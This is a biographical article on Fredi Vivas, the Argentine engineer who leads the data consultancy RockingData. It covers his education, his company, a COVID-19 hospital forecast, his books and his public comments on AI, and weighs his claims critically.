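# Fredi Vivas: career and public commentary on artificial intelligence

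## From journalism to data engineering, up to 2017

Fredi David Vivas is an Argentine systems engineer and the chief executive of RockingData, a data and artificial intelligence (AI) consultancy that he founded with two friends in 2017. He also teaches university courses for working professionals and has written books in Spanish that explain AI to general readers. Argentine newspapers and broadcasters often ask him to explain the technology. Evenpro's *Ciclo Intensivo de IA*, a 2024 brochure from an events firm that offers his talks, lists Télam, Clarín, Infobae, La Nación and Perfil among the outlets that have carried his opinions. The brochure is promotional, but he does receive press coverage. In June 2026 the Mendoza newspaper Los Andes ran two pieces on him within nine days. Laciar, in *Fredi Vivas, a fondo*, interviewed him before a business event in the city, and Chiani, in *Fredi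 Vivas en Ciclo Pilares*, reported on his closing talk there. Both pieces introduce him as a specialist.

Vivas seems to have attracted attention more for his ability to explain things plainly than for any technical discovery. *Ciencia y datos para predecir el futuro*, an article from about 2022 in the Buenos Aires business daily El Cronista, credits him with making difficult things easy and suggests that this comes from his unusual mix of engineering, four years of journalism studies and a love of playing rock. The skill became more useful after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people without technical training began to ask what such a program was. *Fredi Vivas & the Fascination with Understanding How Machines “Think”*, a 2023 interview published by SDGs Universities, presents him as one of the authorities on the subject.

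### Data science, machine learning and predictive models

Data science is the use of statistics and programming to draw usable conclusions from data. In *Humanos en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, slides for a talk to an Argentine farmers' association, Vivas (2023) distinguishes it from analytics. He says analytics covers the past, asking what happened and why, while data science covers the future, asking what will happen and what action to take. Many practitioners would count all four questions as data science, so the distinction is best taken as a teaching device.

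Machine learning is a family of methods in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following handwritten rules. Vivas described it similarly to El Cronista, saying that it finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses past events to anticipate what comes next. It usually produces a predictive model, a program that estimates a future or unknown value from past data.

One of his slides centers on the probability that a person will watch something. Suppose a streaming service has to decide whether to show a viewer, Ana, a new crime series. It looks up 1,000 earlier viewers who, like Ana, had finished two crime series in the previous month, and finds that 700 of them started the new one. A crude predictive model then gives Ana a probability of 700/1,000, or 0.7. The model gets this number from the examples, without anyone writing a rule that people who like crime series will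 want another.

Counting stops working once the service considers more facts, such as the hour, the device and the programmes Ana abandoned halfway, because soon no earlier viewer matches her on all of them. A machine learning program can instead give each fact a weight. It predicts the choices of viewers whose choices the service already knows, compares its predictions with what they did, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. The developers then test the program on viewers they kept out of the training data, since it can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. Even a good model gives only an estimate for people who resemble Ana. Somebody still has to decide whether to show her the series, which is why Vivas treats "what action to take" as a separate question.

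He also distinguishes data jobs by their goals. A data analyst makes recommendations from data, using tools that range from Excel to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A data scientist builds predictive models, usually in the programming language Python. A data engineer makes the data usable for analysts and scientists by moving records out of the systems where they accumulate, cleaning them and storing them, often on rented cloud computers. When Vivas entered the field, it was called big data, a term for data too large for ordinary tools on one machine to handle.

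### Journalism, technical writing and Telefónica

The fullest account of Vivas's early career is a profile from the technology magazine Infotechnology, available on El Cronista's website. The page is dated August 2017, but August 2018 is more likely. According to the profile, RockingData started in the last months of 2017, and Vivas had worked there full time "since January of this year". The profile also gives an estimate of the company's revenue for 2018. He was 37 when it was published, so if the 2018 date is right, he was born in 1980 or 1981.

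Vivas first studied journalism at the Universidad Nacional de Lomas de Zamora, a public university in the southern suburbs of Buenos Aires. Coursalytics' *Fredi Vivas*, an entry in an international directory of executive courses, dates his studies there from 1998 to 2002 but names no degree. El Cronista says only that he studied journalism for four years. Of the three sources, only Infotechnology's magazine profile reports that he graduated as a journalist, in 2002.

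His first technology jobs were producing technical content for an e-learning platform and then working as an editor of a Microsoft portal for Latin America. Infotechnology does not date either job, but the order of its account places both between 2002 and 2007. El Doce, a television channel in Córdoba, reports that he also worked in computer training institutes and had a cybercafé in Buenos Aires, but gives no dates.

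In 2007 he joined Telefónica de Argentina, the telephone company that later traded as Movistar, as a specialist in computer training. The job still involved explaining technology to the people who had to use it. His change of direction came from a second degree, in systems engineering, which he took while working there and finished in 2013. By 2015 he was the company's head of big data projects. Coursalytics lists him in that role until 2018, which fits when he went full time at his own firm, RockingData. He therefore spent about a decade at Telefónica, where he met the two colleagues who became his partners in the firm.

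In the 2023 interview that SDGs Universities republished, Vivas said he had worked on AI for "12 years or so", which would mean he started in about 2011. At that time he was halfway through his engineering degree, and his only recorded post at Telefónica was in training. He may be counting his studies, or earlier data work that no profile mentions. The first job title that supports the claim dates from 2015.

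### Which university gave him the engineering degree

All the accounts describe Vivas as a systems engineer, and the two that give dates list 2013 as the year he finished his degree. Infotechnology reports that he studied at the Universidad Tecnológica Nacional, Argentina's public technical university, but Coursalytics lists the engineering degree as from the Universidad Abierta Interamericana, a private university, with the dates 2007 to 2013. Coursalytics also lists a separate "Master's Degree" from the Universidad Tecnológica Nacional, from 2016 to 2017.

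Evenpro's brochure omits the university and gives the degree two slightly different names, one in the biography and another in the list of credentials below it, so it does not settle the matter. The list also describes Vivas as a graduate of the *Profesorado Universitario en Disciplinas Industriales*, a university teacher-training degree in industrial subjects that the other accounts do not mention. Again, it gives no institution or year.

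The Coursalytics directory's version looks somewhat more likely. It lists both universities with separate dates, and a magazine writer who heard both names in 2018 could easily have attached the engineering degree to the one Vivas had attended more recently. It is harder to explain why a directory would invent six years at a university he never attended. Still, the listing is unsigned, and neither version is backed by a university record.

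The later qualification, which the directory calls a master's, may well be the teacher-training degree. The *Profesorado* would suit a technical university, and a year or two is a plausible length for a teaching course taken by an engineering graduate. The events firm's sales brochure also lists the teaching degree among his credentials but no master's, which the firm would be unlikely to leave out if he had one. If this reading is right, Vivas holds an engineering degree and a teaching degree, and "master's" is the English-language directory's loose label for the second.

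### ImpacTec, Singularity University and 42.city

Nearly every short biography of Vivas mentions his time at Singularity University in Silicon Valley. Wikipedia's *Singularity University* describes it as an American company that sells executive education, runs a business incubator and advises on innovation. Despite its name, it is not an accredited university and gives no traditional qualifications. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts about AI, founded it in 2008 at the NASA Research Park in California.

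Some accounts exaggerate Singularity University's link with NASA. Infotechnology says Google and NASA fund the institution, El Doce calls it the university of Google and NASA, and Evenpro adds "NASA + GOOGLE" in brackets after describing Vivas as an alumnus. *Rob Nail, CEO de Singularity University*, El Cronista's interview with its then chief executive, lists Google as one of several corporate backers, alongside Cisco, Nokia and Autodesk, and mentions NASA only in the name of the research park. Nail called the project "non-traditional" and said its main themes were water, food, energy, the environment, education, global health, poverty and security.

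Vivas won a place at Singularity University through ImpacTec, a contest for inventive Argentines. El Cronista's *Noah Mamet, embajador de los Estados Unidos*, a report on a meeting of earlier winners, lists the organisers as the Buenos Aires city government, Singularity University and Socialab, an incubator for social projects. One winner at the meeting, Federico Ast, had proposed Crowdjury, an online justice system that would spread the work of judging among many people and rely on blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Another, Juan Francisco Llamazares Vegh, wanted to standardise small-scale biological production so that more people could afford it. A winner from the year before had designed an open platform where scientists, charities and entrepreneurs would develop ways to turn waste into energy. These projects suggest that the judges favoured plans to use technology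 for a public good, and the civic project that Vivas later developed in California was of the same kind.

In 2017 he won the contest and a scholarship to the Global Solutions Program, Singularity University's course for people with projects of this sort. Infotechnology says the course lasted three months, but that is probably rounded up. CienciaPR, a Puerto Rican science network, announced that the 2016 edition would run from 18 June to 28 August, about ten weeks. Puerto Rico filled its place through its own contest, whose conditions show how the programme chose people. Applicants could have any academic or professional background, though the organisers particularly wanted scientists and engineers. They needed an idea that could improve the lives of millions of people within five to ten years.

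That kind of selection suited Vivas, who had finished his engineering degree in his early thirties, after a career in writing and during a second one in corporate training. He told the magazine that it was good to see such a chance go to someone who had graduated late. "I was 36 when I applied," he said, adding that many places would not have taken him, but this one valued the path he had followed.

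Descriptions of what he studied there vary slightly with the audience. Evenpro's brochure lists AI, robotics, biotechnology, neuroscience and nanotechnology, while the Coursalytics entry, in nearly the same sentence, lists AI, machine learning and big data. The longer list fits better with the broad themes that Nail described. Both texts describe "postgraduate studies", which is fair if it means study after a first degree, but the institution awarded no postgraduate degrees.

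During the programme, Vivas won a second, internal innovation contest with 42.city, which he described as "a marketplace of civic technologies". The prize let him stay three more months to work on it. Civic technology is software that helps residents and governments deal with public business, such as reporting a broken street light or tracking a city's spending. A marketplace for it would presumably connect developers with cities that need their tools, but Infotechnology gives only his phrase and names no city or customer. Coursalytics lists him as a co-founder of 42.city from 2017 to 2019, so the project appears to have continued after his stay in California.

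If the 2017 course followed the 2016 calendar, it ended in late August, and the extra three months would have taken him to about the end of November. RockingData officially began in the last months of that year, after he had returned and met with his two friends from Telefónica, so he would have had little time between coming home and starting the company. He told El Doce that he had always meant to return and start a company in Argentina. His connection with Singularity University continued. According to Coursalytics, he led the university's Buenos Aires chapter from 2018, and by the time of the 2024 brochure he had just come back from a second stay in California.

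## RockingData and university teaching, from 2017

Vivas founded RockingData with Diego Oyola and Martín Maffioli, two colleagues from Telefónica who also played in a band with him. Vivas became chief executive. Oyola, a telecommunications engineer aged 34, ran technology, and Maffioli, who was 28 and had a degree in business administration, ran administration. The firm's name comes partly from the band, which Vivas described to Infotechnology as mostly a hobby.

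An article on the firm in *Mujeres líderes* (2022), an issue of the business magazine Prensa Económica, dates the founding to 2018 rather than late 2017, perhaps because Vivas did not go full time until January 2018.

The firm sold consulting in data science and big data to companies in banking, consumer goods, property and energy. Its staff programmed in R and Python, partly because the founders supported open-source software and partly because free tools made a project cheaper to start. They rented cloud computers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Early clients included the brewing multinational AB InBev and the Registro Nacional de Barrios Populares, a state register of Argentina's informal settlements.

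The founders invested US$300,000 of their own money. For 2018 they expected revenue of "$ 2 millones". In Argentina a plain dollar sign means pesos, and the peso lost about half its value that year, so the estimate was worth between US$50,000 and US$105,000. The three founders worked full time, and six freelancers took turns on projects.

### From a vague question to a decision

Clients often came to RockingData without a defined problem. Vivas described two typical requests to Infotechnology. One client had invested in the business the year before and wanted to know how much this had improved the service. Another had data it wasn't using. RockingData would work on the question until it could deliver either a presentation that managers could act on or a model that directly affected the client's return on investment.

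For example, suppose a bank has hired extra staff at half its branches and wants to know whether service improved. The analysts first choose a measure of service that the bank records, such as how long customers wait. They collect the queue records, remove the faulty ones and find that the average wait at those branches fell from 12 minutes to 8. Over the same months, the average wait at the other branches also fell, from 12 minutes to 10, perhaps because customers had moved to the bank's app. The new staff therefore probably account for two minutes of the four-minute drop. A predictive model could then estimate the wait at each branch for a given number of clerks, and the managers would decide whether the shorter wait was worth the wages.

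Vivas stresses that last step. He told El Cronista in about 2022 that the work makes no sense unless somebody in the client's organisation acts on the result. He also wanted the process to become part of the client's daily routine. Participants follow the same order in the practical exercise in Evenpro's 2024 brochure. They define a problem, query the data, look for patterns and finally make a business decision.

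### Growth to about 50 employees

El Doce reported, probably in 2022, that RockingData's revenue had tripled the year before to more than one million dollars. If so, revenue was at least roughly ten times the 2018 estimate. El Cronista reported that by about the same time the firm had 50 employees and had still taken no outside capital. All these figures seem to come from Vivas or the firm.

RockingData's reported clients were mostly large companies. El Doce reports that it helped the drug maker AstraZeneca build up its data engineering skills. Coursalytics adds MercadoLibre, the online marketplace, and YPF, Argentina's state-controlled oil company, but neither Coursalytics nor Evenpro's brochure describes the work or the size of the contracts. Vivas argued to such companies that Netflix and Amazon had taught their customers to expect better service, so the companies were now competing with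 firms that used AI in everything.

RockingData had no central office. Its employees, whom it called "rockers", worked from home and met every three months. Prensa Económica reported that in 2021 the firm was among the winners of Acelerar España, a programme for Latin American start-ups run by the Insud business group, and that it planned to open in Madrid in 2022. One employee had already moved to Spain, and Vivas expected Europe's strict data-protection rules to be a challenge. The later profiles do not mention a Madrid office. The firm saw a shortage of trained people as one of the main limits on its growth, so it created data analytics courses with scholarships.

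In September 2022 LinkedIn included RockingData in its list of top Argentine start-ups. Fintech Nexus, a financial technology news site, lists it fourth of ten, after the finance app Ualá, the payments firm Pomelo and the low-cost airline Flybondi. That order probably follows LinkedIn's ranking, because the same three companies represent Argentina on LinkedIn's regional list, which took the top three from each country.

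The Coursalytics entry generously describes this as recognition for one of the ten start-ups "with the greatest projection". Fredes (2022), in *LinkedIn Publishes for the First Time a List of Top Startups*, wrote that LinkedIn considered start-ups no more than seven years old and looked at growth in headcount, interest in job adverts, users' interaction with the company and how many employees had come from firms on its main list. Fredes concluded that it was more a list of the best start-ups to work for than of the best start-ups. RockingData's place on it is good evidence that the company was hiring and people wanted to join, but LinkedIn did not assess its profits or the quality of its models.

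Little evidence shows how the firm has done since. ZoomInfo's *Rockingdata*, an undated business directory entry, lists 11 to 50 employees and revenue below US$5 million. The 2022 figures fall within both ranges, so the entry does not show whether RockingData has grown or shrunk.

### The COVID-19 forecast

The project Vivas most often gives as an example is a model RockingData built during the pandemic to forecast how many COVID-19 patients would arrive at a hospital over the following 15 days. El Cronista described the hospital only as the one with the second-highest number of cases in Argentina. In the 2023 interview with the education company Ticmas, which SDGs Universities republished, Vivas identified it as the Güemes clinic, a large private hospital in Buenos Aires. He said he had done the work with Diego Pereyra, who wrote a book on the future of health care.

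The model used anonymous data from the emergency room and on previous COVID-19 cases. None of the accounts names the method. Programs of this kind generally look for signs that come before a rise in cases. For example, if COVID-19 cases have usually risen ten days after emergency visits for fever, the program raises its forecast when those visits increase. Predicting two weeks ahead is harder than predicting the next day because the program has no data on the days in between, but it gives a hospital time to act. This hospital used the forecast to organise its wards and emergency shifts, schedule days off for medical staff and recalculate the supplies it needed.

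El Cronista gives the model's "precision" as 98%. In Prensa Económica, in June 2022, Vivas said only that it was above 90%. The two figures are compatible, but a 10% error is five times a 2% error, and neither article explains what the percentage measures. In machine learning, precision normally means the share of a program's positive results that are correct, such as the share of patients it identifies as having a disease who actually have it. This model produced a count of patients, so the 98% must refer to something else.

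The choice of measure matters a great deal, as four days of invented figures show:

| Day | Forecast arrivals | Actual arrivals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 40 | 9 |
| 2 | 49 | 60 | 11 |
| 3 | 49 | 25 | 24 |
| 4 | 49 | 75 | 26 |
| Total | 196 | 200 | 70 |

This model predicts 196 patients over four days and 200 arrive, so its developers could call it 98% accurate. But the daily errors add up to 70 patients, or 35% of all arrivals, which makes it 65% accurate by that measure. The forecast would satisfy someone ordering masks for the whole period, but someone planning shifts would have staff for 49 patients on the fourth day and receive 75.

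A model can also score highly because patient numbers barely changed during the test period. If a hospital receives 100 patients in one week and 102 two weeks later, a forecast of no change would be about 98% accurate. Predicting when cases will start to rise or fall is harder, so a fair test would include such turning points, use data the developers kept out of training, and compare the model with a forecast of no change.

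There seems to be no published evaluation of the Güemes model, which was not unusual. Pereyra Irujo, Velázquez and Perinetti (2023), in *Evaluación cuantitativa de un modelo SEIR para predecir casos de COVID-19*, tested a different model's forecasts one to three weeks ahead and noted that researchers had used such models widely in the pandemic, but evaluation of their performance had been limited. Mendoza (2022) gave both predicted and reported cases for the province of Tucumán. The model predicted 18,640 cases over 21 days, about 9% below the 20,400 reported. This result can't be compared directly with RockingData's, because forecasting for a province differs from forecasting for a single hospital and it is unclear how RockingData calculated its figure.

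By 2023 Vivas was making a more modest claim, telling Ticmas that whether or not the forecast was perfect, it was "much better than having no idea what can happen". This is easier to defend than the 98% figure, and the hospital used the forecast to plan staffing and supplies, which suggests that its managers found it helpful. But a hospital that counts its patients every day already has some idea of what can happen, and no account compares the forecast with what the managers would have guessed without it.

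### Products for small firms

Vivas said that the same algorithm could predict how many new customers would come to a shop. The founders had originally planned for this kind of reuse. In 2018 they intended to look for a niche after the first year, do less consulting and build a product to sell. A software company can sell the same program many times instead of doing new work for each client, as a consultancy must.

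In 2021 RockingData launched what El Cronista called a data science platform for small and medium-sized firms, which had hardly any access to the technology. Seven clients were testing it and giving feedback on how to improve and simplify it. Coursalytics lists Vivas as an adviser in 2020 to IDEA Pyme, a programme for smaller companies. He found that smaller firms had different problems from his large clients and worked at a different pace. He said he wanted everyone, "not just 15 companies", to have access to data science.

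It is unclear what became of the platform. The profiles from 2023 and 2024 do not mention it, and ZoomInfo describes RockingData as a service company with algorithms for recommending products, grouping customers and forecasting demand. The platform probably stayed small or closed, and RockingData seems to have remained mainly a consultancy. Vivas has continued to address companies directly. Chiani reported that he told an audience in Mendoza in 2026 that AI is a tool but does not set a company apart.

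### Philosophers and social scientists on the staff

RockingData also hired people from outside engineering. Vivas told El Cronista that staff with training in philosophy, psychology and the social and political sciences worked on technical questions to help put the data in context. In the Ticmas interview, he said the philosophers thought about how to reduce bias in AI, meaning errors that unfairly affect some groups. He said the firm also needed people who understood law and politics.

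He said that developers should ask, for example, whether an app for transferring money by voice will understand elderly or dyslexic users. A team that looks only at the average error could easily miss the problem, because most users would have no trouble. The idea is sensible, but the interviews do not include the number of philosophers or social scientists at the firm or the name of any project they changed.

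### Teaching at Palermo and San Andrés

Vivas began teaching at universities soon after he started the company. Coursalytics lists him as a professor in 2018 and 2019 at the Universidad de Palermo, a private university in Buenos Aires, where his teaching included the MBA. It also lists him as coordinator, from 2019, of the Big Data programme at the Universidad de San Andrés, another private university in the Buenos Aires area.

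The San Andrés programme is part of executive education, the short courses universities sell to working managers and professionals. Universidad de San Andrés' *Data & AI Strategy* (2024), a flyer for the fifth edition, gives the programme's new name and lists three academic coordinators: Vivas; Walter Sosa Escudero, an economist and senior researcher at Argentina's national research council; and Augusto Salvatto, a political scientist who specialises in innovation and the future of work. The course had eight live online classes on Thursday mornings, 32 hours in all, and required no technical or statistical experience.

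The syllabus is mostly about running data projects. One module covers machine learning and the difference between analytics, big data and AI. Others cover how to form a data team, whether to hire specialists or retrain existing employees, how to present results, and how to keep a company's data accurate and secure. Students also learn to combine big data with "thick data", meaning interviews and observation that help explain why people behave as they do. The final module covers privacy, ethics and social impact, including "human in the loop", the practice of keeping a person involved in automated decisions.

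In the flyer's testimonials, a data science manager with almost 20 years in the field wrote that every class had taught her something at least interesting. Another participant said her earlier courses had been more technical and she had wanted one that would open her mind. The university chose favourable comments, but these two suggest the course was also useful to people who already worked with data.

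The programme had close ties to RockingData. Its 11 teachers and guests included Oyola, Maffioli and two other people from the firm, as well as someone from AB InBev, one of the firm's clients. This gave students access to practitioners and introduced the firm to managers who were about to start data projects and might need a consultant, though there is no evidence that the firm won clients this way.

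According to the flyer, Vivas has a master's in marketing from San Andrés, which the other profiles omit. A university should have accurate records of its own graduates, so he probably has that degree rather than the master's from the Universidad Tecnológica Nacional that Coursalytics lists.

According to Evenpro's brochure, Vivas and Salvatto designed and coordinated a second San Andrés programme, *Descubriendo Data Science*, and Vivas taught postgraduate courses. The flyer lists only Salvatto as that programme's coordinator. Both documents date from 2024, and it is unclear whether Vivas still holds his San Andrés posts in 2026.

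Coursalytics lists Vivas as lead of Singularity University's Buenos Aires chapter but gives no end date for the role. The 2024 brochure calls him a *referente* of Singularity, a loose Spanish term for a leading figure, but its list of credentials describes him only as a Singularity alumnus. He may have stopped leading the chapter by then.

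## Books, interviews and views on AI, 2021 to 2026

Vivas published his first book, on artificial intelligence, in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and public interest in the subject grew. He soon had a talk with the same title as the book.

### Three books for general readers

The Buenos Aires publisher Galerna released Vivas's *¿Cómo piensan las máquinas?* ("How do machines think?"), according to Noticias del 6 (2023), a news site in the province of Misiones. The book is subtitled "artificial intelligence for humans", and its cover shows a robot in the pose of Rodin's *Thinker*. The sales description opens by claiming that an AI wrote part of it. It then gives two everyday uses of AI, forecasting how many flu patients will reach a hospital in 15 days and spotting a fraudulent card payment, and goes on to the technology's limits and risks. The hospital example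 closely resembles RockingData's COVID-19 forecast.

Vivas later said that the book also explored the idea that AI would stop being a separate concept and become part of everything else. This has already happened with spam filters and route planners, which few people think of as AI although both use it.

The title of his book *Invisible* would suit the same idea, but there is no other evidence that the book is about it. Evenpro's August 2024 brochure lists it among his works, so it had appeared by then. Neither the brochure nor a 2026 El Cronista feature that mentions the book gives its publisher, year or argument.

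*Generación IA* is probably the newest of the three, because both of those texts leave it out. The bookseller Casa del Libro summarises the book's argument but gives no date or publisher. Vivas argues that humans and machines no longer compete, because people now think, create and decide with intelligent machines. He supports this with stories of scientists who discover new proteins, artists who create with AI and teachers who work alongside AI assistants. The summary ends with an invitation to stop fearing the technology and use it as an ally.

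These stories show that AI can extend what a person does, but they don't settle whether it will take people's jobs, a question the same summary raises. If a translator with an AI program can do the work of three, the program helps that translator, but the other two may still lose their jobs unless demand for translation grows. Whether AI helps workers as a group depends on how much more work customers want at the lower price.

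### Talks and press coverage

In June 2023 Vivas gave a free talk in Posadas, the capital of Misiones, at the invitation of Silicon Misiones, an organisation that promotes technology in the province. The talk had the same title as his first book. Noticias del 6 announced that he would cover the limits and risks of AI, how to use it responsibly, and the jobs it might create.

In his slides for the farmers' association that September, Vivas showed a poem without naming the writer, then showed it again and identified the writer as the Venezuelan poet Rafael Cadenas. A second poem, about love, was written by a computer program. He also set an 1887 painting by Ivan Kramskoi beside an image from the AI picture generator Midjourney, and showed photographs of people and a cat that don't exist. The audience in effect took a small version of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950,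 in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by its answers. Turing appears a few slides later, in a history of AI that runs from the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot" to ChatGPT.

Vivas makes one small error in the history, dating the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's computer Deep Blue to 1996. Deep Blue won a game that year but lost the match, and it did not win a match against him until 1997.

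Vivas also gave the farmers examples from their own work, such as counting animals with cameras and drones, spotting sick ones and noticing when one is about to give birth. One slide describes a program that recognised 12 kinds of disease or pest in photographs with 92.39% precision, in 20.39 milliseconds each. At about 49 images a second, this is fast enough for video from a drone.

His profiles describe a much wider media presence than can be traced. Noticias del 6 in 2023 and Evenpro in 2024 list the same outlets in almost the same words, including TEDx talks and the city television channel Canal de la Ciudad besides the national newspapers and news sites. Both probably copied a biography that Vivas supplied, and neither gives a date or title for any appearance.

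The articles and interviews that can be traced appeared elsewhere, in Infotechnology, El Cronista, El Doce, Prensa Económica, Ticmas and Los Andes. The list may still be accurate, because television comments and quotations in other people's articles are hard to find years later, and in 2024 the government closed the news service of Télam, the state agency on the list.

Los Andes published the most articles about Vivas, with four between 10 and 25 June 2026. Three previewed his appearance at Pilares IA, a business event in Mendoza, and the newspaper filed its coverage under the event's name. The articles were partly publicity, but they show that the organisers expected him to attract an audience.

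### The 2023 interview with Ticmas

The fullest record of Vivas's opinions is his interview with Ticmas, held in the company's auditorium as part of a series it ran with the Universidad de San Andrés. The copy on SDGs Universities has no date, but Vivas discusses the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the interview took place in late March 2023 or soon after.

Vivas thought ChatGPT mattered mainly because the public could use it. Companies had used AI for fifteen or twenty years, he said, but ordinary people had never had such a powerful tool for free, and a million of them tried it within five days. He also said that OpenAI had moved away from its purpose when it began to charge for the service.

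He also explained why so few companies could build one. Anyone can write an AI program at home in Python at no cost, he said, but training it on huge amounts of text is expensive. When his research team told him they could have made something like GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, he asked what it would have cost. He thought the cost explained OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, which owns the cloud service Azure. The team's claim is partly fair, because Google had published the underlying design in 2017, but money was not the only obstacle. OpenAI had also learned through years of experiments how to train very large models reliably.

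When the interviewer asked how dangerous AI was, Vivas first urged caution about the word "intelligence". He said AI can't feel emotions or have anything like consciousness, although he admitted we don't really know what consciousness is. He said that "learning" and "thinking" are human concepts that people apply to machines for simplicity, and that machines simulate intelligence.

This is a useful correction for someone who believes that a chatbot is fond of them. But if nobody knows what consciousness is, as he admits, nobody can be certain that a machine lacks it. Whether the intelligence is simulated also has little bearing on how dangerous a system is, which depends on what it can do and what people let it control. A chess program may only simulate thinking, but it still wins the game, and a convincing fraudulent email does the same harm whether or not the program that wrote it understands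 the words.

Vivas wanted people to notice how much automation they already lived with. He said most robots look nothing like the Terminator, and gave as examples the software that transfers money after a purchase, recommends films and guides drivers home. He thought health care had fallen behind. Citing Diego Pereyra, his partner on the hospital forecast, he said that it takes 22 minutes to enter the data on an accident into the system, and that people can track a food order in real time but not an ambulance.

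### The pause letter, UNESCO and compulsory training

The pause letter asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time, for at least six months. Vivas thought Musk, who was starting a competitor to OpenAI, might have wanted to hold back the others. He also thought the letter responded to a real problem, because nobody yet understood how large language models would affect society, jobs and the law. He pointed out that Musk could hardly want to stop AI altogether, since his car company Tesla depends on it.

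Vivas called it "Elon Musk's letter", which overstates Musk's role. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter, and Musk was one of many signatories. Musk had given the institute money and registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month, so the commercial motive is plausible in his case. It doesn't explain why Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had no competing chatbot to sell, also signed, and a signatory's motives don't show whether a pause was a good idea.

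The letter's most alarming question, alongside those about disinformation and jobs, was whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation to machines that might outsmart and replace it. Vivas also left this out of his summary, discussing only the effects on society, work and legislation.

Vivas incorrectly said that Musk and Microsoft headed OpenAI when ChatGPT was released and that Musk left afterwards. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 but left its board in 2018, the year before Microsoft first invested and more than four years before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft was a major investor and supplied the computers, but it did not run the company.

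Vivas praised an AI ethics framework from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He described it as a two-year study of good practice in 150 countries and the only text of its kind, and said developers had previously had to imagine for themselves what might go wrong. He almost certainly meant the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. UNESCO did take two years to prepare it, but it is a set of non-binding principles and policies, not a study of what companies do. It was also not the only such text. Argentina had already endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019.

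Vivas was speaking without notes to a general audience, but the mistakes matter because listeners trust him to get the background right. They don't undermine his practical point that developers need a list of questions to ask before they release a product.

His strongest proposal was compulsory AI training for legislators and for society in general. He recalled the American hearings on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, where legislators questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, without seeming to understand their own questions. He said this would keep happening. He believed that knowledge reduces fear, and that people outside technology should help decide how society uses AI.

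A parliament could fairly easily require its members to take a short course. Training everyone is much harder, and Vivas didn't say who would teach it, what it would cover or what would happen to people who refused. He also sells and teaches courses on AI, so he would stand to benefit. The case for training legislators is still good, because they can't write workable rules for a technology they don't understand. But training won't settle disagreements about values. Two legislators who understand how a program screens job applicants may still disagree about whether a company should use it.

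### Two forecasts from 2023

The interviewer suggested that prompt engineering, the craft of writing good instructions for generative AI, might now matter more than programming. Vivas disagreed. He expected people to talk to assistants such as Alexa and Siri instead of typing, and imagined ChatGPT becoming part of other products, such as email, so that prompting could disappear. He gave no firm date, first saying years and then correcting himself to months or weeks.

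AI has since spread into other products, as he expected. The 2026 feature in El Cronista describes a voice assistant that tells Cabify's drivers where to find passengers, and a Buenos Aires property manager whose accounting software processes invoices with built-in AI. But ChatGPT is still a separate product in late 2026, and people still type prompts into it.

Vivas was right that AI would be built into products but, so far, wrong that written prompts would fade away. When AI is built into a product, a developer often writes the prompt, so the user doesn't need to know how. For example, an email program might have a button labelled "make this more polite". When a user presses it, the program sends the draft to a language model with an instruction that a developer wrote months earlier.

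Vivas's prediction about Google was more accurate. In early 2023, when many people thought nobody could catch OpenAI, he expected Google's chatbot Bard to be a strong competitor. He argued that Google had invented the Transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and had been collecting digital data since 1998. Google later renamed Bard to Gemini, and its Gemini models became some of OpenAI's main competitors.

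The forecast was correct, but his reasons don't fully explain the result. Google's invention of the Transformer and the data it had collected since the 1990s may have helped it catch up. But Anthropic, which researchers from OpenAI founded in 2021, had neither advantage and also became a leading rival to OpenAI.

### Advice to companies in 2026

By 2026 Vivas was talking less about what AI is and more about why companies struggle to profit from it. In Laciar's *La inteligencia artificial dejó de ser futuro* he said that AI had stopped being the future, and a week later he told Laciar that it had become a business decision. He also complimented his hosts by describing Mendoza as the kind of place where AI has a real and measurable effect.

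Vivas said individuals can start using AI on their own, but he told El Cronista that organisations face three obstacles. The first is a lack of skills. El Cronista's feature cites a national survey that supports him, carried out in August and September 2025 by a research centre at the Universidad Di Tella and the think tank Fundar. In the survey, 85.6% of those who used AI at work had taught themselves, and almost half of those who didn't use it cited a lack of knowledge or doubts about its usefulness.

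Old computer systems are another obstacle, because companies keep information in programs from different decades that are hard to connect. If a bank's loan system lists a customer as "M. Gómez" and its card system lists her as "María Gómez Paz", a model that combines the two may count her as two people and misjudge how much she owes. Someone has to match the records before the model is useful.

The third obstacle Vivas names is security and trust, and he proposed "trust" as the word of the year. Managers have to know whether to believe an AI system's output. One common remedy, used by the Argentine lender Credicuotas, is to have a language model consult a company's documents before it answers. This usually reduces false answers, though El Cronista claims in its feature that it eliminates them. The model can still misread a document or find the wrong one, so someone needs to check answers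 that matter.

In the same feature, Vivas said that most people in every Argentine company use AI, whether or not they admit it. The survey found that only 27.5% of workers used it for work, so for his claim to hold among workers generally, nearly as many again would have to be using it in secret. The two groups differ, since many Argentines work outside companies of the kind he advises, but he was probably generalising from his clients. He also said that superficial use combined with inflated expectations leads to disappointment. This fits the survey better, since 71% of those who used AI at work did so only to look up information.

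Vivas advised starting from a business problem instead of asking which model is the most advanced. He thought agreement inside a company mattered more than algorithms, because a strategy often stays in a PowerPoint file while marketing, sales and operations follow separate plans. This helps explain why, according to Chiani's report, he told the Mendoza audience that AI is a tool that does not set a company apart. If two rival shops can rent the same model at the same price, neither gains an advantage from having it. A shop can still gain an advantage if it has better records of what its customers buy, or if its staff act on the forecasts.

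The advice is sensible, and it also suits a consultant, because clients who buy a model from Google or OpenAI may still pay RockingData to organise their data. Grupo ST, an Argentine insurance group and recent client, hired the firm to speed up its data strategy.

### Santiago Bilinkis and the risk of losing control

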